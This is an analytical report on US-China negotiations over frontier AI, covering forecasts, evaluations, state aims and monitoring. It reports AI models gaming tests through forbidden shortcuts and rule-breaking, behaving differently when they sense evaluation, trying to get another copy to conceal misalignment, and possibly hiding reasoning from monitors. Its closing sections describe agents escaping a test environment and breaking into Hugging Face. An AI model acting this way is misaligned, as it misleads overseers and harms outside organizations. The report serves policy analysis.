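The longer-term forecasts differ far more. Many concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can perform a broad range of important tasks at least as well as people. The papers collected in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) use very different timelines. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the views of a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the views of a group that earlier published a scenario of very rapid progress.

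| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Miles Brundage | Computers do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people | By the end of 2027 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | A leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Median of mid-2028 |
| Superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute | AI outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | Median of 2047 |
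| Experts, Forecasting Research Institute | The same | Median of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065 |
| Sarah Kreps | AI reasons, learns and plans on its own across many fields | In 15 to 30 years, so about 2040 to 2055 |

The forecast dates differ partly because the forecasts use different milestones, and AI could replace programmers long before it outperformed lawyers. The panel's dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and they refer to the year when most panelists will agree that it exists. But Brundage's milestone is close to the panel's, and his date is 23 years earlier than the experts' median.

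Even forecasts for a few months ahead can go out of date quickly. In April and May 2026, the panel's experts predicted that the longest task any AI could complete with 80% reliability on METR's benchmark would rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR added a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Kokotajlo had recently moved his own median earlier, from late 2029, and the AI Futures Project later reported that its timelines had shortened slightly again.

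In an earlier report on the same panel, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) attributed roughly half of the variation in experts' forecasts to each expert's own uncertainty and half to disagreement between experts. Because experts disagree, governments that consult different ones may enter negotiations with different expectations, even if every expert is honest. In Forethought's example of a deal between the United States and China, an equal split failed when each side was confident it would win.

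Research could clarify within months what present systems can do, by using harder tasks and detecting cheating better, although developers may release stronger models before the results are of much use. Research is much less likely to show soon what systems will do in the 2030s. Developers are also guessing about that, even if they see the next model before anyone else does.

### Whether systems do as they are told

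GPT-5.6 Sol found and used forbidden shortcuts, which makes its ability harder to measure but is also evidence about its obedience. On GDPx, models broke at least one task rule in 196 of 200 cybersecurity trials, according to Tamindir. Brundage says developers find it increasingly easy to build systems that know what people want, but harder to ensure that the systems care. These failures happened in tests, but separate incidents in 2026 affected real organizations.

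A model that recognizes it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol was substantially aware of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. OpenAI also told METR of incidents, including some in which the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment, meaning conduct at odds with its developers' intentions.

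METR found this record somewhat reassuring because OpenAI had detected the misconduct and reported it. By the same reasoning, METR could become more worried if future models seemed to misbehave much less, since they might have learned to escape detection.

Passing a safety test is weak evidence that an AI model is obedient if disobedient models can also pass easily. Suppose an evaluator thinks a new model is 80% likely to be obedient, and an obedient model passes the test 95% of the time. A pass should raise the evaluator's confidence to 95% if a disobedient model passes only 20% of the time, but to only 81% if a disobedient model recognizes the test and passes 90% of the time. Screening states has the same weakness when an ill-intentioned applicant can easily meet the entry conditions.

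Evaluators can also read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, but this works only while that reasoning is a fairly reliable guide to what the model will do. If a developer penalized a model in training for objectionable reasoning, the model might learn to hide the reasoning and keep the behavior. METR credits OpenAI with avoiding such training. It adds that the usual pre-release testing cannot establish whether models are merely getting better at evading their monitors, because finding out requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

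Outside evaluators rarely have that access. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks over ten business days. Anthropic could review and edit the published summary, which did not assess the model's alignment. METR had somewhat broader access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it examine their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning. The exercise did not help governments learn about Chinese models, because all four companies are American.

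Developers sometimes hold a model back because of their own tests. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had abandoned the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope. A foreign government that reads about such a decision learns that the developer was worried, but it would need the test results to judge whether its own country's models might have the same fault.

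In the near future, better tests may expose more misbehavior by AI models, but they are unlikely to prove that a capable model reliably follows instructions. Everyone shares some of this uncertainty, because even developers do not fully understand how their models work. But developers know how they trained a model and what went wrong inside the company, while governments may know neither.

### Whether AI could cancel nuclear deterrence

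Even if governments knew exactly what an AI system could do and that it would obey, they might not know how much power it would give its owner. Karl Mueller lists four advantages that AGI's advocates have predicted for a state that has it: irresistible military and cyber power, invulnerability to attack, explosive economic growth, and the ability to manipulate an adversary's politics. Katzke and Futerman assume a decisive advantage of this kind in their trust dilemma.

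The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI would confer such an advantage over a nuclear-armed state. Nuclear weapons let a country destroy an opponent's cities without first defeating its army, so even a weaker state can deter an invasion. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with that of the United States, but its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon thinks a rival enriched by AI would be deterred in the same way.

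To escape nuclear retaliation, a state would need either a first strike that destroyed virtually all of its opponent's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defense. A first strike would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores almost simultaneously. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to succeed, and no one could rehearse the whole operation. A hypothetical plan with 1,000 independent steps, each with a 99.9% chance of working, would have only about a 37% chance of succeeding.

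A defender could make the task harder still with decoys, random movements and communications cut off from outside networks. An attacker facing a missile shield could use missiles that change course unpredictably, or smuggle in small nuclear devices the way traffickers smuggle drugs. Fearon makes an exception for an AI capable of something like mind control, but he considers this fanciful.

Fearon's argument has limits that matter for an agreement. It applies to states with well-designed nuclear forces, so countries without such forces or a reliable nuclear ally have more reason to fear a rival's lead. It also doesn't rule out smaller gains, such as better targeting that could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. AI might also temporarily weaken existing deterrents and set off a dangerous arms race to restore them. He offers no considered view on AI systems that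 threaten security on their own.

Fearon expects the larger danger to come from individuals and small groups, whom AI could help to make biological or chemical weapons. The United States and China could have a common interest in preventing this, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. If he is right, some of the fear that a rival seeks domination through AI is misplaced, and a government could discover this without learning anything new about the rival's intentions.

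But fear can drive policy even when it is mistaken. Mueller argues that stability depends less on when AGI arrives or what it can do than on what leaders believe about both. An attacker needs great confidence before it attempts a disarming strike, and Fearon thinks no one could honestly have it. A government afraid of being disarmed might act on a much lower probability that such a strike would succeed. Uncertainty about AI could therefore deter a leading state from using its advantage, but also tempt a rival to sabotage the leader's data centers before that advantage exists.

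More research will probably not settle this question soon, because no experiment can reproduce a nuclear war. Research can still test narrower claims, such as that AI could track submarines well enough for an attacker to destroy them all. Armed forces, like AI developers, have private knowledge relevant to this question. They know about weaknesses in their own systems that neither rivals nor AI companies know about, and they have strong reasons to keep them secret.

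### What developers know and governments do not

Governments can fund research together when no one knows how a model will behave after its release. But if one company already knows, governments need it to tell them the truth, and they have to decide whether to believe it.

The assessment of Anthropic has both problems. The company had the right to remove non-public information from the published text, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers can see METR's conclusion but must largely take the reasoning on trust. Access to the removed evidence reduced the uncertainty, but METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together.

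Some of the private knowledge concerned unreleased models, including three for which Anthropic had completed training runs between July and October. As thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), someone who saw only the released models could argue that capability had jumped once, with no lasting change of pace. The unreleased models made that interpretation much harder to defend, so a government that relied on public data could have misjudged the trend.

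Anthropic's public and private accounts also differed in emphasis. In August, the company said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less sure in private, where it put its central estimate just below a factor of two and acknowledged that the speedup might plausibly have exceeded two.

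Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removals by saying that the evidence was commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes his statement, in which he concedes that the removals make METR's work harder to check. His reason is a serious one, because publishing ways to speed up progress could increase the danger that the research is meant to measure. But a developer with something embarrassing to hide could give the same reason, so outsiders cannot judge a company's honesty from its secrecy alone.

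McCandlish also observed that policymakers struggle to judge the pace of AI progress from outside the companies. A government can therefore be uninformed about its own country's developers as well as foreign ones. Koremenos and colleagues' theory treats states as the actors, and screening can at best reveal what a government wants. A government could sincerely assure its partners that no dangerous model existed in its country and be wrong because a company had not told it about one.

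### Ambiguity or speed

Uncertainty about the technology can also make states more uncertain about each other. Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period before AGI arrives when governments do not know how far their rivals have got or what they intend. She draws on the "security dilemma" described by the political scientist Robert Jervis, in which one state's attempt to protect itself makes another feel less safe. A state that cannot tell whether a new capability is defensive or offensive assumes it is offensive.

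Observers can count missiles, but progress in AI is harder to measure because much of it lies in datasets, private code and computing clusters. Kreps therefore thinks that a fast and visible advance toward AGI could be safer than a slow and secret one. If developed, AGI could help governments predict how a crisis might unfold and how each side would interpret the other's moves. In fast-moving crises, she writes, "aligning forecasts becomes more important than aligning intentions."

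Brundage considers the speed of AI development the danger. Competition encourages developers to cut corners, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all said in their safety policies that they may relax safeguards if others do. He writes that companies test models for days or weeks, whereas two years earlier they sometimes held models back for months. The Cold War powers had years to develop hotlines and a common understanding of deterrence, but a lead in AI could change hands within weeks or months.

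Brundage agrees that AI's mix of civilian and military uses is likely to encourage states to assume the worst about a rival's progress and aims. If so, the uncertainties that the rational design scheme separates are connected in practice.

Kreps's case for speed is weaker than her case against ambiguity. It assumes a moderate level of transparency, with published evaluations and visible computing resources, but at Anthropic faster progress came with heavily redacted evidence. Her historical example, the nuclear crises between 1945 and 1962, also counts partly against her, because the superpowers misjudged each other even though the United States had already used the atomic bomb and everyone knew that it worked. The arrival of AGI might likewise settle whether the technology works but leave governments unsure how many systems a rival had and what it planned to do with them.

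Slowing down alone would not remove the ambiguity either, since a slow, secret race would prolong the conditions that worry Kreps. Brundage proposes common safety standards with independent audits, which would make progress more visible without requiring it to be fast. It would still matter what the audits disclosed, because in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, close rivals that learned each other's capabilities cut back on safety to win.

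## Documents, statements and negotiations: what is known of states' aims

An audit can show how far a rival's developers have got, but not what their government wants to do with a lead. Other governments judge that from strategy papers, leaders' remarks and actions. Much of this material is what game theorists call cheap talk, meaning messages that a state loses nothing by sending and so could send whatever its aims. The United States and China, the two leaders in frontier AI, have produced a lot of it.

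### Words and acts in Washington and Beijing

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, opens with the claim that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. China's State Council decided in 2017 to make the country the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. In August 2025 it added the AI Plus policy, which aims for more than 70% take-up of smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The American wording sounds more aggressive, but the White House may have chosen it for voters and investors. China's innovation goal also implies overtaking the United States, though it doesn't mention the country.

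Leaders' remarks are no easier to interpret. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that President Trump announced "joint guardrails" with China at a press conference on November 20, 2026, and also said that "whoever wins SI wins". SI stands for "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI since September. President Xi Jinping has said that AI must develop under human control, but a government that wanted to reassure its rivals while it raced would say the same.

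A state's actions are better evidence of its aims when it has to give something up to take them. On November 16, the US Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American AI chips through data centers in third countries. The rule requires licenses for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. It took effect on November 19, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Xi had hugged Trump at the airport the day before, but the hug is weaker evidence because Xi gave up very little by offering it. The rule reduces American companies' sales, burdens friendly countries and invites retaliation, so it shows that Washington will accept losses to slow China's AI.

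Spending and regulation are weaker evidence of what governments want from each other. Companies do much of the spending, and their plans reflect what investors expect to earn. In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced plans to invest up to $500 billion in American data centers over four years, and the next month Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud computing and AI over three years. China has required providers of public generative AI services to follow content and security rules since 2023, while in January 2025 President Trump revoked an order that required developers of the most powerful models to report safety tests to the government. China's rules protect the Communist Party's control of information as well as the public's safety, so they don't show that China would hold back in a contest with another state.

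Even a costly act may fit more than one aim, as the table shows.

| Act | A state seeking dominance might do it to | A state afraid of its rival might do it to |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict chip exports (United States) | keep its rival permanently behind | keep a hostile power from getting ahead |
| Build a domestic chip industry (China) | overtake its rival without depending on it | survive being cut off |
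| Let outsiders download advanced models (Chinese developers) | make other countries depend on its technology | win users and partners despite foreign restrictions |
| Hold talks on AI safety (both) | learn its rival's weaknesses | avoid an accidental conflict |

A state's offer to let the other side's inspectors into its most advanced data centers would make it easier to tell the two kinds of state apart, because a state planning to use a secret lead would have much more to lose by making that offer. The agreements the two governments announced in 2026 contain no offer like this.

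### Whether China is racing for superintelligence

Analysts disagree about whether China wants to be the first to build superintelligence or mainly wants to use AI widely. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and the analyst Selina Xu took the second view in a 2025 essay in *The New York Times*. They contrasted Silicon Valley's fixation on superhuman AI with China's focus on using existing systems. The AI Plus targets support this view, as does Xi Jinping's call in April 2025 to orient AI development toward applications.

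Official and company statements also support the other view, that China is interested in artificial general intelligence (AGI). In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, called for attention to AGI's development. The founder of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, has named AGI as his company's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive has spoken of moving beyond it to superintelligence. In *Wuhan's AI Development* (2025), William Hannas and colleagues at Georgetown University describe how Wuhan is introducing AI into industry, commerce and public administration. They interpret this as a path to AGI, since systems that work in the real world can learn from it. If they are right, China's emphasis on wide use is poor evidence that it has no interest in AGI.

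China's chip purchases offer another kind of evidence about its aims. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese buyers had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced American AI chip they can buy under license, while China tried to build its own (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). A government that expected superintelligence within a year or two, and thought it decisive, would presumably want every chip it could get, so the low orders suggest that Beijing is planning over a longer period. But orders may also have been low because Chinese companies could rent better chips abroad until Washington tightened the rules, or because Beijing fears depending on a supplier that Washington controls.

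A shortage of chips can also make a country seem uninterested in racing to develop more advanced AI. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind, and a country short of chips has good reason to concentrate on using the models it has. If its supply improved, it might join the race.

Both governments may also be pursuing several aims at once. In an article cited in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre distinguish five AI races between the two countries.

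The dispute affects how a foreign government should interpret China's signature on an agreement. A promise not to build superintelligence would signal a major concession from a state that badly wanted it. A state that mainly wanted better factories and hospitals would give up little by making the same promise, and would reveal little about its other aims. The foreign government would already need to know something about China's aims to tell which kind of promise it had received.

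### One agreement, two accounts

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments would hold talks on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Observers gave nearly opposite explanations for the American interest in talks. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington feared losing its lead, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, thought Trump felt free to approve talks because he was confident that the United States was ahead.

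*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials gave another reason for the talks, which they expected to give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. A state seeking dominance would value such insight at least as much as one seeking safety.

China and the US held their first dialogue on AI in September as part of a regular round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led it. Discussing AI within trade negotiations could tempt either side to offer concessions on AI safety in return for concessions on chips or tariffs, which would make its positions on safety harder to interpret.

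Days later, after Xi's state visit to Washington, each government published its own account of what the two leaders had agreed. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives the American account. The Chinese account is in etnet's *【ＡＩ】美國將「人工智能」改稱「超級智能」，中國外交部：尊重有關提法*, a Hong Kong report that sets the two texts side by side.

| | White House | Chinese government |
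|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A communication channel for AI incidents |
| Terminology | Both sides agreed to say "super intelligence" | No mention of any such agreement |

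Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" "super intelligence" as a new name for AI. According to The Straits Times' *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI*, Beijing neither confirmed nor denied this, and China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording. If two governments do not give the same account of whether they agreed on a word, outsiders should be careful about relying on either one's account of the other's intentions.

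Researchers generally reserve "superintelligence" for systems that do not yet exist, but officials may use the word more loosely. When an American official says that the country must win the superintelligence race, a Chinese analyst cannot easily tell whether the official means better chatbots or a system that could overpower China.

The two accounts were similar in substance but gave little detail, and neither government explained which incidents would justify using the channel. A reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether this narrow arrangement reflected American thinking more than China's own preference for broad, multilateral rules. According to Zaobao's *AI合作机制偏美方思路？*, the spokesman answered that China still wanted the United Nations to be the main channel but was willing to keep talking to Washington. Beijing had also recently founded its own AI organization, so accepting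 the bilateral talks did not commit it to the American approach.

### What came of the November exchange

Before the leaders met again, in Shenzhen, each side indicated what it wanted to discuss. Bessent expected an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", as quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. On the Chinese side, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to the state broadcaster, listed shared grades of risk, rules for reporting incidents and a larger role for other countries. The reporting rules would specify which incidents counted, how quickly a government had to report them and what would happen if it did not.

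Most of these topics concern the technology and each side's conduct. Although the two governments deeply distrust each other's aims, they had chosen to begin with how to test a model and when to call each other.

The American and Chinese accounts of the Shenzhen meeting on November 19 again differed. Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to the Xinhua account quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control". Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" the next day. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them.

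The military understanding appears in none of the written statements from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. It is broader but vaguer than the understanding of November 2024, in which Xi and President Biden affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* observes that the two governments would still have to settle which operations count as major and how much a human must do. Until they define such terms, the promise barely constrains either of them, since an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds is involved in the decision.

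After the leaders' meeting, the two sides still planned to hold the promised dialogue between officials. Within days, UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that they had scheduled it for November 27, and on November 24 Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) described it as due that month. Two months after the September summit, the leaders had added an oral understanding and a promise of guardrails, but the detailed work on testing and incidents was still to come.

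### Mistaking a belief for an aim

A government that races because it thinks AI is safe behaves much like one that races because it wants to dominate others. Both build data centers, guard their chips and resist limits, though they may want quite different things. The first government differs from a cautious one only in what it believes about the technology.

Invented figures show how hard it is to tell the cases apart. Suppose a catastrophe would be a loss of 100 for any government, and each government races whenever it expects to do better by racing than by holding back. The last column gives the risk of catastrophe at which racing and holding back are equally good.

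| Government | Value of winning safely | Loss from holding back | Stops racing if it puts the risk above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest aims, no fear of its rival | 20 | 0 | 17% |
| Modest aims, afraid of its rival | 20 | 20 | 33% |
| Seeks dominance | 60 | 0 | 38% |

If all three governments put the risk at 5%, they all race and an observer cannot tell them apart. If shared test results convinced them that it was 25%, the first would stop. At 35%, only the government that sought dominance would continue, and above 38% it would stop too. A government's response to evidence can therefore reveal its aims, but only if the evidence puts the risk at a level where some governments would stop and others would continue. The frightened government wants the same prize as the first and is harder to stop only because it expects to suffer if it holds back. Assurances about its rival could lower the highest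 risk it would accept to 17%.

Trump's reasons for changing his position on AI are unclear. He had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, and in Shenzhen he called the technology "almost completely good". A day later he said it "may be too super" and needed guardrails. KJZZ calls this a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China, and notes that growing technology outages had led him to replace the White House cyber director. The outages may have changed his view of the risk without changing his wish to win. But he may also have been responding to voters, since his party had just lost ground in the midterm elections and voters of both parties had opposed unlimited data center construction.

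Beliefs and wants are also hard to separate because what a government wants can influence what it believes. A government that expects to gain from racing has a reason to persuade itself that racing is safe and to distrust a competitor's warnings. If US officials showed Chinese officials evidence that a class of models was dangerous, the Chinese officials might suspect a trick to slow their country down. Kertzer and colleagues' work on costly signals suggests that the most distrustful officials would be the least likely to change their minds. Evidence that Chinese researchers could reproduce would be harder to dismiss.

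In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University suggests that the most realistic goal for the US-China dialogue is to discuss how each country sees the risks of advanced AI and what it can do at home to reduce them. Either government could say some of this without meaning it, but the discussion would still give each side specific claims to check against the other's later behavior, such as whether it delayed a model that its own experts had described as unsafe.

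Karl Mueller's distinction between strategic reality and strategic perception implies that a government could attack a rival's AI facilities over a danger that does not exist. The government may even doubt that AI will ever let one state disarm another, yet worry that its rival expects this and will act on that belief.

According to the volume's editors, Mueller sorts the ways to avert such an attack into protection, threats and reassurance. A state can harden or hide its AI facilities, threaten to retaliate, or offer transparency and shared technology. These methods may conflict. Hiding a data center makes it harder to attack but gives a suspicious rival less evidence that its purpose is peaceful. A state also cannot easily punish sabotage or a cyberattack that it cannot trace, which weakens its threats.

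### Aims that are unformed, divided or temporary

The American government has been openly divided over which chips to sell to China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favored selling chips, while Bessent has taken a harder line and said he was frustrated by the Commerce Department's delays in restricting some chips. Trump has acknowledged both positions. Within a few days in November, he said that China should get only older chips, that he would accept selling it none, and that it might get Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips in two or three years, once better ones existed.

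These statements could come from a government that had not decided what it wanted. If so, better intelligence would not help Beijing, because there would be no settled American aim to discover. Chinese officials could instead try to influence what Washington decides. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told The Straits Times in *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* that newly exposed divisions in Washington were driving the latest controls. She thought Xi's team needed to negotiate "night and day" with the friendlier parts of the administration. China's leaders argue less in public, so their government may look more united than it is.

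Aims also change with the people in charge. Trump ended Biden's reporting rule for AI developers on his first day back in office. In Shenzhen, he assured Xi that their countries would get along while both men stayed in power, but he had only about two years of his term left. The setting for the AI talks could change before he leaves office, because the trade truce runs only until January 10, 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

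Entry terms that screen for good intentions show what a government was willing to accept when it joined. If, hypothetically, a member's policy had a 10% chance of turning hostile each year, a member that joined in good faith would have about a 41% chance of having turned within five years. Demanding entry terms can slow such a change if they create laws and agencies that a new leader would find hard to remove. Otherwise, an agreement needs some continuing burden that keeps testing members, as the penalty for using an escape clause does in trade agreements.

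### Aims that evidence would not change

Some aims seem plain. Bessent said of the AI race, "We must stay ahead," on the same day he praised the military understanding, and he described Chinese models as dangerous. Pete Hegseth, head of the US military's department, had announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says that China's military has sought to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries. After the May summit, the Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) concluded that strategic competition was unchanged and that future meetings would manage tensions without resolving the core conflicts.

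A government could keep hostile aims like these whatever scientists learned about AI. China's claim to Taiwan does not depend on what language models can do. If tests showed that military AI was unreliable, a government planning to use force would probably wait, or pay engineers to fix the faults, and then go ahead. Better evidence that the systems obeyed their operators might even encourage it. In the illustration above, a government that valued winning at 400 would race until it put the risk of catastrophe at 80%, and no realistic test is likely to establish a risk that high.

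This objection is a good reason not to expect shared research to reconcile the two powers. It is a weaker reason for screening, which is a way to discover aims that a state can hide. If the members of an agreement already know that Washington and Beijing each mean to lead, they learn nothing from an entry test that reveals this, and they have to decide whether they can accept a rival whose aims they already know.

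The main thing that is clear about the two governments' aims is that both want to win. Nothing they have said or done so far settles how much risk each would accept, whether it would stop if the other did, or what it would do with a decisive lead. Those are the aims that matter most for an agreement on frontier AI.

States with opposed aims can also have narrow interests in common. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of September may already be close to the most that the United States and China can achieve together, because China is near enough to the United States to believe it can catch up. He still expects talks to help both governments understand the risks. Even if they distrust each other's ambitions, both can want a call when an AI agent accidentally shuts down a hospital.

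## Monitoring and incidents: whether a state's conduct can be seen and told from an accident

Uncertainty about behavior is the third candidate for the main problem in frontier AI. Two governments might have compatible aims and agree about the dangers, yet refuse to sign a limit that neither could check. Likewise, a call about an AI accident helps only if the caller knows what happened and the other government believes the account. In the theory of rational design, the remedy is a central source of information, but a central body can pass on only what someone can find out.

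### Why inspection might expose too much

In a chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control. A technology falls into this zone when outsiders cannot easily tell its military uses from its civilian ones and both the economy and the armed forces depend on it. Inspectors then have to examine software and data closely to catch a violation, but because the technology is so widely used, this also exposes military weaknesses and industrial secrets. Monitoring strict enough to catch cheating would therefore reveal more than states would accept.

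Nuclear inspections largely avoid this problem. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can visit a power plant without learning much about the country's conventional forces, because nuclear work takes place at a limited number of dedicated sites. Vaynman and Volpe think this is why states accepted such intrusive visits, and why an "IAEA for AI" would fail. To check what a general-purpose model was for, inspectors would probably need its algorithms, its training data and details of how its owner used it.

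AI may also make other weapons harder to identify. A warship needs quarters for its crew, but a crewless cargo ship fitted with missile launchers could look like any other cargo ship. Drones that monitor crops could scout a battlefield with minor changes.

These boundaries can shift with policy as well as technology. In the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s, they had moved missiles into hardened underground silos to survive an attack and left space rockets above ground. This made the two easy to tell apart, although neither government had done it for that reason. Vaynman and Volpe want states to mark military AI deliberately, for example by running it on separate hardware, and propose a cartel of leading states and companies to enforce the rules. But a state could leave a secret military system unmarked,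 and a copy of a program is much easier to hide than a missile silo.

### A superintelligence project as a possible exception

Katzke and Futerman apply the same two tests, taken from Vaynman and Volpe, and accept that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but they make an exception for a project to build superintelligence. Such a project would need the largest data centers, which would distinguish it from most civilian AI, and nothing in the economy would depend on it until it succeeded. States could limit what inspectors learned by keeping the computers that train superintelligence away from those that run military AI. Katzke and Futerman also expect governments to tolerate some exposure because an agreement would be so valuable to them.

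Vaynman and Volpe mainly discuss how a technology is used, such as whether a drone or a program serves an army, whereas Katzke and Futerman discuss the construction of one kind of system. An inspector who cannot tell what a model is for may still be able to tell that someone is training a very large one. A ban on certain military uses could therefore be impossible to verify even if a limit on the size of training runs could be verified.

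Vaynman and Volpe disagree with Katzke and Futerman about the leading AI companies. Vaynman and Volpe apply their argument to general-purpose models and to artificial general intelligence, which private companies are developing for commercial reasons. A company needs an enormous data center to train its next product, as a superintelligence project would. From outside, the two might look the same until late in development, and even the developer might not know in advance how capable the result would be. Katzke and Futerman say only that a superintelligence project would differ from *most* civilian AI, and the exceptions are the systems that an agreement on frontier AI would cover.

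An agreement could avoid this difficulty by limiting every training run above a certain size, whatever its purpose. Inspectors would then have to measure how much computing a run used instead of judging its purpose. But the limit would also stop commercial models, so governments would give up more by accepting it.

### What outsiders could observe

Katzke and Futerman rely on several kinds of monitoring that could cover for one another's gaps. The table adds the main limit of each.

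| Source of evidence | What it could show | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites and other national intelligence | Construction of very large data centers | What the computers inside are doing |
| Monitoring features built into AI chips | Whether someone is using many chips together for a large training run | Chips that lack the features |
| Outside auditors | A developer's records, tests and safeguards | Whatever the developer withholds |
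| Whistleblowers | A secret project or a false declaration | Projects whose staff stay silent |

Satellite images of a construction site show only what a rival could already see, so this part of the monitoring does not expose too much. But Katzke and Futerman acknowledge in a footnote that control would become harder if developers learned to spread a training run over many sites, or to train equally capable systems with much less computing power. Their optimism therefore depends on present methods of building AI. They consider political will a bigger obstacle than technology, and their trust dilemma does not require perfect verification.

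None of these methods reliably shows what a finished model does from day to day. Vaynman and Volpe assume that breakthroughs will remain fairly visible because companies profit from publicity, though they warn that a public commercial program could hide military work. Companies also use powerful models internally before announcing them. In two incidents in 2026, AI agents, which carry out long tasks largely on their own, broke into other organizations' computers while OpenAI was training or testing them. Both incidents involved unreleased models. Counting OpenAI's chips and data centers that summer would have given an inspector no reason to suspect the break-ins.

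### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, without the safeguards it applies to its public products. The models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models and datasets. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), the main attack began on July 8 and peaked on July 11–13.

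When Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16, it could tell that AI agents had carried out the attack, but not whose they were. In the statement quoted in The Hacker News' *World's Largest AI Model Repository Hugging Face Breached by Autonomous AI Agent* (2026), the company referred to an "attacker" and did not know which model the attacker had used. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a customer worried about its own data. An internal monitoring tool raised an alert on July 19, OpenAI found evidence against its own agents on July 20, and it publicly accepted responsibility on July 21. OpenAI needed information from Hugging Face to recognize its own agents' conduct. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI realized what had happened when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and learned that Hugging Face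 had already done so.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several earlier warning signs. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, later found that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts and probed the site from May 13. OpenAI had disclosed part of this activity in August. It acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders made them public.

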